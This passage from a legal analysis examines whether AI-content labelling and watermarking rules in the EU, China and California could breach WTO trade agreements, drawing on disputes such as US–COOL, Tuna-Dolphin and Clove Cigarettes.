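A phone that runs an image generator on its own chip is also a good, but Article 50(2) of the AI Act covers any system that generates images, whether it runs on a phone or in a data centre. The TBT Agreement probably still applies to the phone, because the palm oil panel accepted that there can be more than one way to identify the products a measure covers, and Article 50(2) affects how an imported phone has to work. The EU could reply that panels sometimes look for a measure's "centre of gravity", meaning its core features, and that the core of the AI Act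 is a set of duties on companies that provide AI systems. The phone maker could also ship the phone without the generator and let the buyer download it.

Lawyers disagree about how to classify downloads. A program on a disc is a good, but the same program sent over the internet may be a service. Sekine, in *EU’s AI Regulation and International Economic Law*, gives the example of AI navigation software, which a driver can buy as a dedicated device or as a phone app. The United States has tended to favour treating downloads like goods, which would give sellers the broader protection of the GATT. The EU has long argued that they are services.

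That position is awkward for the EU. Sekine notes that the AI Act mainly treats AI systems as products, and the EU notified the draft to the TBT Committee in 2021. A complainant would cite the notification, although it is not a legal admission.

The hotel's picture comes from a cloud service. If the picture were a product, rules requiring a label or mark on it would meet all three conditions, because AI pictures are an identifiable group, the label is a characteristic, and the law compels it. But the TBT Agreement does not cover services, and the hotel may have bought one. It pays to use a company's computers, types a request and receives a file, much as it might pay a translation agency and receive a text.

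On the other hand, the hotel can store the file, sell it or print it. If it prints the picture in brochures and ships them abroad, the brochures are goods. The Appellate Body held in *Canada – Periodicals* (1997) that a magazine is a good even though its articles and advertisements have attributes of services. But that ruling relied on the magazine being a physical product. A picture delivered from the cloud has no physical form when it crosses the border, so a panel would more likely classify its delivery as a service.

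### Production methods that leave no trace

Even if a panel accepted the picture as a product, the defending government could argue that "AI-generated" describes a production method rather than a characteristic of the picture. In principle, a person and an AI system could produce identical pictures.

The definition of a technical regulation offers some support for each side. Its first sentence covers product characteristics or "their related processes and production methods". Mexico proposed this narrow wording during the negotiations to exclude methods that do not affect the product's characteristics. The second sentence says that a technical regulation may "also include or deal exclusively with" labelling and marking requirements "as they apply to a product, process or production method". Because this sentence omits the word "related", some lawyers conclude that a labelling rule can concern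 a method that leaves no trace in the product. Others read the second sentence as an illustration of the first, with the same limit.

*EC – Seal Products* shows how the limit can defeat a TBT claim. In 2009 the EU banned seal products, largely because many Europeans objected to how hunters killed the animals. It exempted products from hunts by Inuit and other indigenous communities and from some small hunts to manage fish stocks. Canada and Norway complained, and the panel found that the rules were a technical regulation.

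The Appellate Body reversed that finding in May 2014. It considered that only the ban on goods containing seal might lay down product characteristics, according to the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The EU Seal Products Measure Is Not a Technical Regulation* (2014). Under the exceptions, market access depended on who had hunted the seal and why, which can't be determined by inspecting a pelt. According to the WTO's summary of the case, the Appellate Body did not decide whether the rules laid down "related" production methods. It said only that a method would need a sufficient connection to the product's characteristics to count as related.

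Until this ruling, the Appellate Body had agreed with panels in almost all TBT disputes that the measures set out product characteristics, according to *What is a Technical Regulation in the TBT Agreement*. The paper also treats the coverage of production methods as unsettled.

The palm oil panel later took a broader view of characteristics. The EU sets its member states targets for renewable energy in transport. It limits how much biofuel from food and feed crops can count towards them and is phasing out fuel from crops whose expansion pushes farming into carbon-rich land such as forest. In practice, the phase-out applies only to palm oil. The EU argued that its rules concerned the environmental effects of production.

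The WTO panel disagreed. It reasoned that a fuel's raw material helps to define the fuel objectively, so being made from a particular crop is a product characteristic. It accepted that the criteria for selecting the crops concerned land use, but treated them as an intermediate step. The EU warned that this reasoning would turn every country's tariff schedule, which sorts goods by raw material, into technical regulations. The panel replied that a tariff schedule sets duties and does not prescribe what a product must be like. Because it had found a product characteristic, the panel too left open the question of "related" methods. A separate panel on Indonesia's parallel complaint also found that the rules were technical regulations, and the WTO's members adopted its report on 24 February 2025, according to Climate Case Chart, a database of climate litigation.

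An AI picture resembles both cases. One could compare the model to the palm oil, because it produces the picture and shapes how it looks, and software can sometimes detect that a model made it. One could also compare the model to the seal hunter, because viewers often cannot tell who or what made a picture, which is why governments require marks.

The answer may differ even within Article 50. A picture is a deep fake partly because of what it shows, such as a real hotel, which is plainly a characteristic of the picture. The exemption for AI text depends on human review and editorial responsibility, which readers cannot detect from the text itself, so it looks more like the exception for Inuit hunts.

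The objection is weaker against a label or a mark than against a ban. AI transparency rules consist largely of labelling and marking requirements, which the definition mentions by name, whereas the seal rules did not depend on a label. The tuna rule also helps a complainant, because the fish in a dolphin-safe can may be identical to the fish in any other. That precedent is not conclusive, however. The United States contested only whether the rule was mandatory, so the Appellate Body did not have to decide whether a label can concern a method that leaves no trace in the product.

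### Why a label can be optional and still mandatory

The United States argued that its tuna rule could not be mandatory because canners were free to leave the label off. One of the three panellists agreed, but the Appellate Body did not. It reasoned, in a passage quoted in the palm oil panel's report, that the definition of a technical regulation does not mention market access, so a rule can be mandatory even if products that ignore it remain on sale. The US law controlled any claim that a can was dolphin-safe. *Tuna-Dolphin II*, an analysis of the ruling, observes that it did not require the tuna itself to be dolphin-safe.

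The palm oil panel extended this reasoning. Companies could lawfully sell palm-based biofuel that did not count towards the EU's targets, but there was little or no demand for it. The panel found it sufficient that the rules controlled access to a segment of the market.

Article 50 is compulsory, so the question of whether a measure is mandatory matters mainly for the EU's Code of Practice and the Commission's icons. The tuna rule was mandatory because an American canner could not use a rival definition of dolphin-safe. By contrast, a company can comply with Article 50 without signing the Code, and a hotel can design its own label instead of using the icons. Taken by itself, the Code looks more like a standard in the TBT sense, or like official guidance. If it is a standard, the rules for standards in the TBT Agreement's annex would apply to it instead of that agreement's Article 2.

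A complainant could still present Article 50 and the Code as a single measure. According to the WTO's case summary, the challenged measure in the tuna case consisted of a statute, its implementing regulations and a federal appeals court ruling. Signing the Code is already the easier way to comply. If national authorities routinely rejected other methods, or if platforms and advertisers refused content without the Code's marks, the Code would become hard to avoid. Article 50 has applied for only four months, which is too short to show such a pattern.

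The closest AI counterpart to the tuna label would be a law that gave a claim such as "made without AI" a single legal definition. Publishers could omit the claim, but those who made it would have to meet that definition.

### The services route

The GATS covers services supplied across a border, including over the internet. This was disputed in *US – Gambling*, in which Antigua and Barbuda challenged American laws that stopped its online betting companies from serving customers in the United States. The panel held in 2004 that a commitment on cross-border supply covers every means of delivery, such as post, telephone and the internet, unless the member specifies otherwise in its schedule. It linked this to a principle of "technological neutrality".

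The United States also argued that it had never intended to open its market to foreign gambling. But in 2005 the Appellate Body held that the entry "other recreational services (except sporting)" in the US schedule covered gambling and betting.

China lost a similar argument in *China – Publications and Audiovisual Products*. It had made a commitment on "sound recording distribution services" when it joined the WTO, and argued that this covered only the distribution of physical products such as CDs. The Appellate Body ruled in 2009 that the words were generic enough for their scope to change over time, so they also covered music sent over the internet. The panel had reached the same result without relying on technological neutrality, and left the principle's legal status open.

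These rulings make it easier to apply old commitments to new technology. For example, a 1994 commitment to open the market for data processing could cover an AI image generator. But both rulings concerned activities that the parties already accepted as services, and neither established whether a downloaded file is a good.

In every sector, GATS requires a member to publish its rules and, unless it has listed an exemption, to treat services from all other members equally well. A member must open its market and treat foreign suppliers no worse than domestic ones only where it has made a commitment, subject to any limits it listed.

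| Sector | EU | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer services | Broad commitments | Commitments on several services, including software and data processing | Broad commitments |
| Audiovisual services | None | Limited commitments, including on distribution of recordings | Broad commitments |

The choice between these two sectors could decide a complaint against the EU. The EU has protected its freedom to support European film and television for decades, so it would have good reason to call an AI video generator an audiovisual service, while a complainant would call it a computer service. The 1991 list of sectors that most members used for their schedules also has entries for photography and advertising, either of which might fit the hotel's picture. Soprana's doctoral thesis, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2022), identifies the classification of AI services as one factor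 that determines how far the GATS limits governments.

Even a clear commitment would not necessarily prohibit a labelling rule. In *US – Gambling*, the ban on remote betting breached the market-access duty because it amounted to a quota of zero. A labelling rule sets no quota, and a foreign company can keep serving customers if it marks its output. Sekine sees a possible breach where the AI Act keeps a service off the EU market altogether, which is more relevant to the Act's bans than to the labelling rules in Article 50.

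The GATS rules on domestic regulation fit better. Article VI covers licensing, qualification requirements and "technical standards", which the agreement does not define. According to Sekine, negotiators have worked with a definition that covers measures laying down "the characteristics of a service or the manner in which it is supplied". A duty to mark pictures would fit the first half of that definition, and a duty to show a notice in a chat window, which is hard to classify under the TBT Agreement, would fit the second.

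Article VI:5 gives a complainant weaker grounds than the TBT Agreement does. It applies only in sectors with commitments, and the complainant must show that the technical standard both undermines the commitment and fails the article's criteria, for instance by being more burdensome than necessary to ensure the quality of the service. That test fits AI labels poorly, because a label exists mainly to inform people who see the output and does little for the quality of the generator.

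The complainant must also show that nobody could reasonably have expected such a standard when the member made its commitment. Nobody in 1994 expected rules on AI watermarks, although the defending government could argue that rules against deception were always foreseeable.

International standards also matter less here, because a panel must take account of them only if the challenged member applies them. Nearly seventy members, including the EU, China and the United States, agreed on further rules for domestic regulation in 2021, but these contain no general necessity test. For technical standards, they mainly encourage open and transparent drafting.

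### The argument over the AI Act

Legal scholars have mostly examined the AI Act's bans under trade law, since these have applied for longer than Article 50. *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (Soprana, 2024) examines the prohibitions on certain AI systems, including those used for social scoring, and finds that they could conflict with both agreements. Article 2 of the TBT Agreement applies to the bans only if they are technical regulations. One can argue from the asbestos case that they are, because the Act identifies a group of products by a forbidden feature and bars them from the market, just as the French decree barred anything containing asbestos.

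That argument applies only partly to Article 50. Labelling and marking requirements fit the definition better than a ban does, because the treaty lists them. But Article 50 often attaches the duty to the output, and a picture delivered from the cloud is harder to call a product than an AI system placed on the market.

Sekine accepts that AI can be traded as a good, a service or both, but focuses on the GATS because the EU prefers that agreement for digital deliveries. Fang (2025), in *欧盟《人工智能法案》在GATS规则下的合法性* (the legality of the EU AI Act under GATS rules), also tests the bans as restrictions on services. Sekine concludes that the Act can be consistent with WTO law but doubts that WTO law is suited to judging it. The GATS dates from 1994, and the outcome of a case would probably depend on the agreement's exceptions, which Sekine considers too black-and-white for AI regulation. Sekine sees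 newer trade agreements on the digital economy as a better place to write rules.

WTO members already discuss digital products, including AI, in the TBT Committee, even though the theory is unsettled (Azevedo, 2024, *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*). Some governments object that services do not belong there. In a formal dispute, a careful complainant would bring claims under both the goods and services agreements, as the United States did in *China – Publications*, where the Appellate Body found that China's rules on importing films also affected trade in goods.

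### Who answers for California

A complaint about California's AI Transparency Act would name the United States. Article 3 of the TBT Agreement requires a central government to take reasonable measures to make its states comply, and forbids it to require or encourage them to break the rules.

Under Article 14.4, the central government cannot excuse a poor result by pointing to its efforts. A member can start a dispute if those efforts have not produced satisfactory results and its trade interests are significantly affected. To be satisfactory, the results must be equivalent to those the agreement would require if the state were itself a WTO member. Trump's executive order of December 2025 could help a complainant, since it shows that the federal government has at least some means to act against state AI laws.

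The GATS has the same effect more directly, because it counts measures by regional and local governments as measures by the member. In *US – Gambling* the panel found the laws of four US states in breach. The Appellate Body reversed that finding because Antigua had not properly made its case against the state laws. A government that challenges California would therefore have to explain exactly how the state's act breaks the rules. If the United States lost and California kept its law, the winner could ask to raise tariffs on American goods from any state.

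### The lapsed moratorium on digital duties

From 1998 until 2026, WTO members promised not to charge customs duties on "electronic transmissions". The promise covered software and audiovisual content and expired on 30 March, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026). At that month's ministerial conference in Cameroon, Brazil and Turkey blocked an extension to the end of 2030 that all 164 other members supported, according to USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026). Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that the WTO's General Council did not revive the promise when it met on 5 and 6 October.

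Few sellers are likely to notice the moratorium's lapse soon. IISD's *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (2026) predicts no rush to impose duties, because they are difficult to collect. The moratorium also lapsed between 1999 and 2001, and many countries have promised in other agreements not to charge such duties, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. One of these agreements is a digital trade deal that a group of WTO members concluded in 2024 and decided in Yaoundé to put into effect, according to Digital Watch's *WTO Ministerial*. Its place at the WTO is in dispute. At the October meeting, the United States criticised the WTO's director-general for accepting the agreement's deposit, while the EU defended her right to do so, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026).

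A panel could not determine from the moratorium or its end whether an AI picture is a good. For most of 28 years, members promised to leave downloads duty-free while disagreeing about whether downloads were goods or services. A government that now taxed downloads at the border would reveal its own view but could not bind other members. Indonesia created tariff lines for software and other digital goods in 2018, with a duty of zero, and other members did not change their positions as a result. The moratorium also covered only customs duties, not labelling requirements.

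Negotiators also avoided the question in the CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade agreement. It protects "digital products", including images, but a footnote to the definition leaves open whether trade in them is trade in goods or in services.

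## When a label discriminates against foreign suppliers

If an AI labelling rule counts as a technical regulation, a government that objects to it would probably start with Article 2.1 of the TBT Agreement, which forbids discrimination. In 2012 the Appellate Body decided three disputes, over cigarettes, tuna and meat, in which the complainants invoked both Article 2.1 and the necessity test in Article 2.2. The complainants won all three under Article 2.1 and none under Article 2.2.

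Article 50, China's Labelling Measures and California's act do not single out foreign companies, but they could still be discriminatory. Article 2.1 covers both de jure discrimination, where the text of a rule treats foreign products worse, and de facto discrimination, where the text is neutral but the rule puts foreign products at a disadvantage in practice.

### How the test works

The complainant has to show that the foreign product and a domestic one are "like", which depends mainly on how closely they compete. It also has to show that the rule has a detrimental impact, meaning that it worsens the conditions of competition for the group of imported products compared with the group of like domestic products. If it shows both, the rule is a breach unless the panel finds that the impact "stems exclusively from a legitimate regulatory distinction".

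In its report on meat labels, the WTO Appellate Body explained that a measure has a detrimental impact if it causes imports to lose competitive opportunities. A complainant need not prove that its sales fell. If shops stop buying a foreign product purely because of their own calculations of cost and benefit, the government has not discriminated. But if the measure gives shops a reason to avoid imports, the harm counts even if the law does not require them to do so.

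The Appellate Body introduced the phrase "legitimate regulatory distinction", which does not appear in Article 2.1, because every technical regulation distinguishes between products, and some distinctions made for good reasons will hurt imports more than domestic goods. The GATT deals with such cases through the exceptions in Article XX, but the TBT Agreement has no equivalent list. Howse (2012), in *More from Rob Howse on the Clove Cigarettes Case*, defends the Appellate Body's approach and traces it to the balance between regulation and trade in the TBT preamble and in Article XX.

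A distinction is legitimate only if it is even-handed in design and application. Panels look at how the rule works in its market, including market shares, consumer preferences and past trade. The complainant must make an initial case that the rule is not even-handed, and the defending government can then rebut it.

### Clove cigarettes and the calibration test

The Appellate Body first applied this test in *US – Clove Cigarettes*. A 2009 US law banned cigarettes with flavours such as clove, strawberry and chocolate to reduce smoking among young people, but it exempted menthol. Clove cigarettes had about 0.1% of the American market and came mostly from Indonesia, according to the American Society of International Law. A quarter of American smokers used menthol cigarettes, which were mostly made in the United States. Indonesia complained that the law banned its product but allowed a competing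 American one.

The panel had interpreted likeness in light of the law's health purpose. The Appellate Body held that likeness concerns competition, and that health concerns matter at this stage only if they affect competition, for instance by changing what people buy. It still found the two kinds of cigarettes alike. According to ASIL's *The WTO Appellate Body Outlaws Discrimination in U.S. Flavored Cigarette Ban*, the Appellate Body relied on the panel's finding that young people considered them similar for starting to smoke.

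The ban clearly harmed Indonesian exports, so the Appellate Body had to decide whether the United States had a good reason to treat menthol differently. The United States argued that a menthol ban would leave millions of smokers with withdrawal symptoms and create a black market. The Appellate Body was not persuaded, because regular cigarettes would remain on sale. *The Cloves AB Report* (2012) discusses the Appellate Body's observation that flavouring appeals to young people because it masks the harshness of tobacco. Menthol also masks it, so the exemption undercut the purpose of the law, and it mostly benefited American manufacturers.

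In the tuna dispute, the Appellate Body asked whether the conditions for the "dolphin-safe" label were "calibrated" to the risks that different fishing methods posed to dolphins in different parts of the ocean. Its 2012 report already had a subsection on calibration, but the idea became central in the later rounds. A government may impose stricter conditions on some products than on others if the difference matches a difference in risk. The original US rule failed because it addressed harm from setting nets on dolphins but largely ignored harm from other methods elsewhere. The 2016 version passed after the United States tightened the requirements where the risk was higher.

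Under calibration, a government could require a stronger mark on realistic video than on cartoons if realistic video is more likely to deceive. It would find it harder to defend stricter conditions for one realistic video generator than for another whose output is just as convincing. The Appellate Body used calibration to assess whether the tuna rule was even-handed, but did not make it a separate requirement for every label.

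### The dispute over meat labels

*US – COOL* is the closest precedent for a duty to record where something came from. COOL stands for country-of-origin labelling. Under farm laws of 2002 and 2008 and a detailed regulation of 2009, large American grocery stores had to label beef and pork with its origin. The regulation defined origin by where the animal was born, raised and slaughtered, and sorted fresh cuts into four categories:

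| Category | Where the animal was born, raised and slaughtered | What the label had to state |
|---|---|---|
| A | All three in the United States | United States |
| B | Born abroad, raised and slaughtered in the United States | All the countries, in any order |
| C | Born and raised abroad, slaughtered in the United States | All the countries, with the United States not first |
| D | All three abroad | The country of origin in the customs papers |

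Companies could use looser labels when they mixed meat from different categories on the same production day. A package of purely American beef could then carry a label such as "Product of Mexico and the United States".

To get these labels right, everyone in the supply chain had to know each animal's history. Ranchers had to pass this information to feedlots, feedlots had to pass it to slaughterhouses, and each had to keep records for a year in case of an audit. The regulation did not require companies to keep foreign and American animals apart, but doing so was the practical way to keep accurate records. Slaughterhouses that handled animals of more origins had to do more sorting.

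Handling animals of only one origin was cheapest. That origin was usually the United States, because Canada and Mexico could not supply enough animals to meet American demand. Fewer slaughterhouses accepted foreign animals, and some that did took them only at certain times. The panel also found evidence that major slaughterhouses paid $40 to $60 less per head for imported livestock.

Shoppers received little of the information that producers had collected. A label that named Canada and the United States did not show where the animal was born or raised. Even a shopper who knew the four categories could not rely on a label that named several countries, because of the rules on mixing. Much of the meat had no label. The labelling rules exempted restaurants, processed products such as cooked or smoked meat, and shops that sold less than $230,000 worth of fruit and vegetables a year, so a butcher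 who sold only meat did not have to label it. Ranchers had to keep records for all their animals because they rarely knew where each would end up.

Canada and Mexico won before the panel in November 2011 and on appeal in June 2012. The Appellate Body found that the record-keeping put imported livestock at a disadvantage. It also found that the need to inform shoppers could not explain this burden, because so little of the information reached them. It saw no "rational basis for this disconnect" in the panel's findings or the evidence, and concluded that the burden was arbitrary and unjustifiable.

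The ruling is controversial. Mavroidis and Saggi (2014), in *What is not so Cool about US–COOL Regulations?*, argue that the Appellate Body lacked enough information to reach it and used the wrong method. Their first point has some merit, because the panel had finished its report before the Appellate Body formulated its test in *US – Clove Cigarettes*, so nobody had gathered evidence with that test in mind. A law journal article, *US–COOL*, objects that the ruling severely restricts government agencies' ability to require labels that help consumers.

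The United States responded in 2013 by requiring labels to state where the animal was born, raised and slaughtered, and companies could no longer use the looser labels for mixed meat. But this made record-keeping more burdensome, and the exemptions for restaurants, processed food and small shops remained. On 18 May 2015 the Appellate Body upheld a finding that the amended rule still discriminated, according to the WTO's summary. The rule discriminated because much of the meat still reached consumers with no label, even though its producers bore the full cost of tracking it.

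On 7 December 2015, an arbitrator capped annual retaliation at C$1,054.729 million for Canada and US$227.758 million for Mexico, according to Mondaq (2015). Canada had asked for almost three times as much, including C$2,045 million for lost export revenue and C$1,023.1 million for lower livestock prices within Canada. The arbitrator rejected Canada's method and made its own calculation. Reuters' *Canada, Mexico win $1 billion sanctions against US. in meat spat* (2015) put the combined total at about US$1 billion.

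Congress repealed the requirement for beef and pork eleven days later, as part of a spending bill. The Agriculture Department stopped enforcing it the same day, according to its *Statement from Agriculture Secretary Tom Vilsack on the Country of Origin Labeling* (2015). The House of Representatives had already voted for repeal in June, so the threat of retaliation was not the only reason. Still, the United States kept the core of its tuna rule but gave up the meat label entirely when it faced about six times as much retaliation.

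Mandatory origin labels for beef may return. *Trump signs order directing USDA to look at mandatory country of origin* (Heppner, 2026) reports that on 4 September 2026 President Trump ordered a 90-day review of whether existing law allows them. The Senate Agriculture Committee had backed such labels the month before, and a stricter definition for voluntary "Product of USA" claims has applied since January. In mySteinbach's *World Trade Organization no longer viable for addressing trade disputes*, the general manager of Manitoba Pork, an association of Canadian producers, warns that farmers can no longer count on the WTO process that ended the earlier labels. The WTO has no working Appellate Body, which supports that view because a losing government can block a panel report by appealing it.

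### Whether hidden marks have the same flaw

Hidden marks also contain a lot of information that few people may see. California and China make generators embed details such as a reference number for each picture. But a viewer on a Chinese platform typically sees only a short notice that the content is AI-generated, and large platforms in California do not have to show users the data until January 2027. If a screenshot removes the metadata, the viewer may see nothing.

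This mismatch alone would not make the rules unlawful. It mattered in the meat dispute because the record-keeping gave slaughterhouses a reason to avoid foreign animals. Hidden marks usually have no such effect, because a generator has to add the same mark wherever its owner is based and doesn't have to keep foreign pictures apart from domestic ones. A complainant would probably fail to show a detrimental impact, so the panel would not need to decide whether the record-keeping was justified.

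An advertising agency that combines pictures from several generators is in a position more like a slaughterhouse's. Suppose a rule requires it to preserve every picture's provenance data, and domestic generators all use one format while foreign ones use another. The agency could save money by using only domestic generators. If many agencies did so, foreign companies would have a complaint similar to Canada's.

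The defending government would still have better arguments than the United States had. The United States said its meat rule was meant to inform consumers, but the 2009 labels on mixed-origin meat didn't let shoppers work out where the animal was born. By contrast, a viewer with an intact file and the right tool can read most of what the generator recorded. Hidden marks also help platforms identify AI content automatically and help investigators trace it. A government that had justified its rule only as information for viewers would find it harder to explain why each picture needs a reference number.

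The exemptions raise a similar problem. In the EU, a hobbyist who posts a deep fake for purely personal reasons does not have to label it, but the generator's provider still has to ensure it is marked, because the provider cannot know how people will use the picture. Ranchers similarly kept records for meat that ended up in restaurants. But the hidden mark remains useful without a visible label, as long as it survives, because a platform can still read it.

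### What a disguised restriction is

Governments often accuse each other of hiding protectionism behind a respectable purpose. GATT Article XX can excuse a measure that breaches the agreement if the measure serves a listed purpose, such as protecting health, and is necessary for or related to that purpose, depending on the exception. But under the article's introductory clause, which lawyers call the chapeau, the government must not apply the measure in a way that amounts to arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail, or to a "disguised restriction on international trade", the treaty's phrase for hidden protectionism.

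The introductory clause of GATS Article XIV imposes almost the same condition on measures that affect services, but refers to a disguised restriction on "trade in services". The TBT Agreement uses this language only in its preamble, where it qualifies a government's right to protect health, the environment and consumers at the level it considers appropriate. The preamble creates no separate ground for a complaint, but the Appellate Body uses it to interpret Article 2.1. A distinction that amounts to arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination is not even-handed, so it is not legitimate.

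A trade restriction can be "disguised" without being secret, if it discriminates unjustifiably under cover of a permitted purpose. The Appellate Body interpreted the term this way in its first case, *US – Gasoline* (1996), in which Venezuela and Brazil complained about American rules on cleaner petrol. Most US refiners could measure their progress against their own past petrol quality, while foreign refiners generally had to meet a fixed standard. The United States had published the rules and said it could not easily check foreign refiners' data. The Appellate Body ruled that the United States had not done enough to seek help from the foreign governments, and found both unjustifiable discrimination and a disguised restriction.

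A complainant does not have to prove a protectionist motive. Canada and Mexico argued that the real purpose of the meat labels was to protect American ranchers. The panel accepted instead that the purpose was to inform consumers, but the labels still failed under Article 2.1. An AI labelling rule could fail in the same way even if the officials who wrote it only wanted to prevent deception.

### Why the purpose counts later for services

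If AI pictures are services, a panel would consider the purpose of a labelling rule at a different stage. The leading case is *Argentina – Financial Services*, which Panama brought against Argentine tax and financial rules. Argentina treated services from countries that did not share tax information less generously than those from countries that did. The panel thought it should take such "regulatory aspects" into account when deciding whether the treatment was less favourable.

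The Appellate Body reversed that reasoning in April 2016. *Purpose in Non-Discrimination Obligations and Exceptions* (2016) explains that the Appellate Body held that the non-discrimination duties in GATS Articles II and XVII concern a measure's effect on competition, and that its purpose should be considered under the exceptions. The Appellate Body also faulted how the panel had determined that the services were "like", so Argentina was not found to have discriminated. The law firm White & Case notes that likeness under the GATS depends on the competitive relationship between services and their suppliers, much as it does for goods.

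| | TBT Article 2.1 | GATS Articles II and XVII |
|---|---|---|
| When the purpose counts | When the panel decides whether there is discrimination | Afterwards, under the exceptions in Article XIV |
| Which purposes qualify | The text contains no closed list | Those that Article XIV lists |
| Who has to prove the point | The complainant makes an initial case, then the defendant rebuts it | The defendant |

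This makes it harder to defend a rule that disadvantages foreign services. A government could rely on the GATS exception for measures necessary to secure compliance with other laws, including laws against deceptive and fraudulent practices. It would have to identify such a law, show that the labelling rule was necessary to enforce it, and satisfy the exception's introductory clause. In a sector without commitments, however, a complainant could object only to worse treatment than another foreign country receives.

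### Whether AI-made and human-made works are like

Most complaints about AI labels would compare foreign AI pictures with domestic AI pictures, which are obviously "like" products. The comparison with human-made work would matter if a country imported most of its AI pictures but made most of its photographs and drawings at home. A rule that burdened only AI content would then fall mainly on foreign suppliers, as the American ban on clove cigarettes did.

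Panels usually compare products by their physical properties, their uses, consumers' tastes and habits, and their tariff classification. An AI picture and a photograph can have identical pixels. A hotel that needs a generic beach for a brochure can use either and may choose on price, but a newspaper that needs proof of a flood cannot use an AI picture. Some collectors and readers also care who made a work, even if they can't see any difference.

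Whether synthetic pictures and other pictures are "like" products depends on the market. In *US – Clove Cigarettes*, the Appellate Body accepted that products can be like even if only some consumers treat them as substitutes. That would favour a complainant in stock photography or advertising. In *EC – Asbestos*, however, it considered the health risks of asbestos fibres when deciding whether they were like safer fibres, partly because such risks affect what buyers want. Buyers' distrust of synthetic pictures could also weigh against likeness if the defending government had good evidence of it.

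Even if AI-made and human-made pictures were like products, a government would have a strong reason to treat them differently. People may mistake a realistic AI picture for a record of a real event, and a label can correct that. Exempting human-made fakes weakens this argument, because a skilled editor can make a hotel appear to be on the seafront without AI and deceive travellers just as well. A complainant would compare this exemption to the one for menthol cigarettes. The government could answer that AI lets anyone produce convincing fakes quickly and in large numbers, so the risk is greater. That seems a better explanation than the United States gave for exempting menthol, because it relates directly to the rule's purpose.

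### A rule that accepts only national marks

Suppose a country requires every AI-generated picture to carry metadata in a national format, signed with a certificate from an issuer established in that country. A foreign company's C2PA manifest would not meet the requirement, even if it contained the same information and a secure signature.

The format and the issuer raise different problems. Anyone can fill in a metadata field whose specification is public, and a single format makes it cheaper for platforms to check pictures. Domestic companies must comply too. Foreign companies that already use C2PA would bear an extra cost, but it may be too small to affect competition. A complainant would have a better case if the format relied on technology that only domestic companies could license, or if the government gave domestic companies the specification months before foreign companies got it.

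The restriction on issuers is much harder to defend. The government could argue that a signature is only as reliable as the body that vouches for the signer, so it must be able to inspect that body and shut it down if it issues certificates to fraudsters. C2PA keeps a list of trusted authorities for this reason. But the country where an issuer is established is a poor measure of how carefully it checks its customers. The United States made a similar argument about verification in *US – Gasoline* and lost because it had not properly explored cooperation with other governments. A country could protect itself by publishing security criteria and admitting any foreign issuer that met them and agreed to audits.

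Foreign certificate issuers would have a separate complaint under the GATS, because the rule explicitly excludes them. If the country had made a full commitment in that sector, the exclusion would breach its duty to treat foreign issuers as well as domestic ones, and the country would have to rely on an exception.

### A user threshold that catches mostly foreign firms

Suppose a marking rule applies only to generators with more than a million monthly users. Nine companies exceed the threshold, and eight of them are foreign. Of the forty below it, thirty-five are domestic. The rule covers most foreign suppliers and almost no domestic ones, even though it does not mention nationality.

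A complainant would point out that a fake from a small generator can deceive as many people as one from a large generator once it spreads. If the label is meant to prevent deception, the exemption leaves much of it unaddressed and mostly benefits domestic suppliers. *Chile – Alcoholic Beverages* is a similar GATT tax case. Chile taxed spirits by alcohol content, with rates that rose steeply between 35% and 39% alcohol. About three quarters of domestic production fell into the lowest band and about 95% of the competing imports into the highest. The Appellate Body found a breach in December 1999, although the same scale applied to everyone.

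The government's best answer is that a company's size is relevant to the risk. Popular generators produce more pictures, so inspecting a large company covers more of what people see. Building a watermark and a detection tool also costs a small company more per user. The threshold exempts small foreign companies, and domestic companies will have to comply as they grow past it.

That answer is more likely to succeed if regulators took the threshold of one million users from a study of compliance costs than if the largest exempt domestic company has 950,000 users. Counting only local users would also fit the purpose better than counting users worldwide. A worldwide count could catch a foreign company with only a few thousand customers in the country while exempting a local competitor with ten times as many there.

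California had a million-user threshold until September 2026. It would have been a poor target for a discrimination complaint because many of the generators that exceeded it were American, and its removal means the issue no longer arises there. A government that wants to keep a threshold could reduce the risk of a complaint by requiring a basic hidden mark from everyone and reserving expensive duties, such as running a public detector, for large companies.

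### A rule that flags unmarked foreign content

The third rule requires social media platforms to put a "suspected AI" notice on any picture from abroad that lacks a hidden mark. Domestic pictures without a mark get no notice. Unlike the user threshold, this rule explicitly discriminates by origin.

Foreign photographers would suffer most. Most genuine photographs reach viewers without provenance data, so the notice would cast doubt on honest work and could reduce its commercial value. A domestic photographer with an identical file would not face this problem. Because the law requires the notice, the government could not blame the platforms for the effect.

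The government could argue that its stricter rule for foreign pictures is calibrated to a higher risk. Its own law requires domestic generators to mark their pictures, but the government cannot inspect generators abroad, where the law may not require marks. On this argument, an unmarked foreign picture is less likely to be genuine than an unmarked domestic one.

This argument depends on assumptions that are unlikely to hold. People in the home country can use foreign generators or run free models on their own computers without adding a mark, and they can remove marks from domestic pictures by taking a screenshot. The rule also treats pictures from a country with strict marking duties the same as pictures from a country with none, which is hard to reconcile with a ban on unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail. Platforms would also struggle to establish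 where a picture came from if, for example, someone took it in Lisbon, edited it in Toronto and uploaded it in Seoul.

This rule would be the hardest of the three to defend. The notice appears next to the picture and binds the platform, so a panel might well assess it under the GATS. The calibration argument could then help only under the exceptions, where the government would have to prove that the rule was necessary.

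A neutral rule would flag any picture in which the platform detected traces of AI, regardless of the picture's origin, as China's "suspected" notice does. Foreign suppliers could still complain of de facto discrimination if platforms recognised only the national metadata field, because a properly signed C2PA picture could then receive a "suspected" notice while a domestic picture received a "confirmed" one. To establish a detrimental impact, they would have to show that viewers or advertisers treat the two notices differently. The government could remove most of the problem by requiring platforms to read both formats.

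## When a disclosure rule restricts trade more than necessary

A labelling rule can treat domestic and foreign companies alike and still breach the TBT Agreement. Article 2.2 forbids technical regulations that restrict trade more than necessary, so a government could use it to challenge a marking duty even if the duty costs every company the same.

### How the necessity test works

The complainant has to prove that the rule restricts trade more than a legitimate objective requires. Preventing deception and protecting national security are both legitimate objectives. Under the preamble to the WTO's TBT Agreement, governments may act against deception at the levels they consider appropriate. A panel therefore cannot require a government to accept more deception from fake pictures in order to increase trade.

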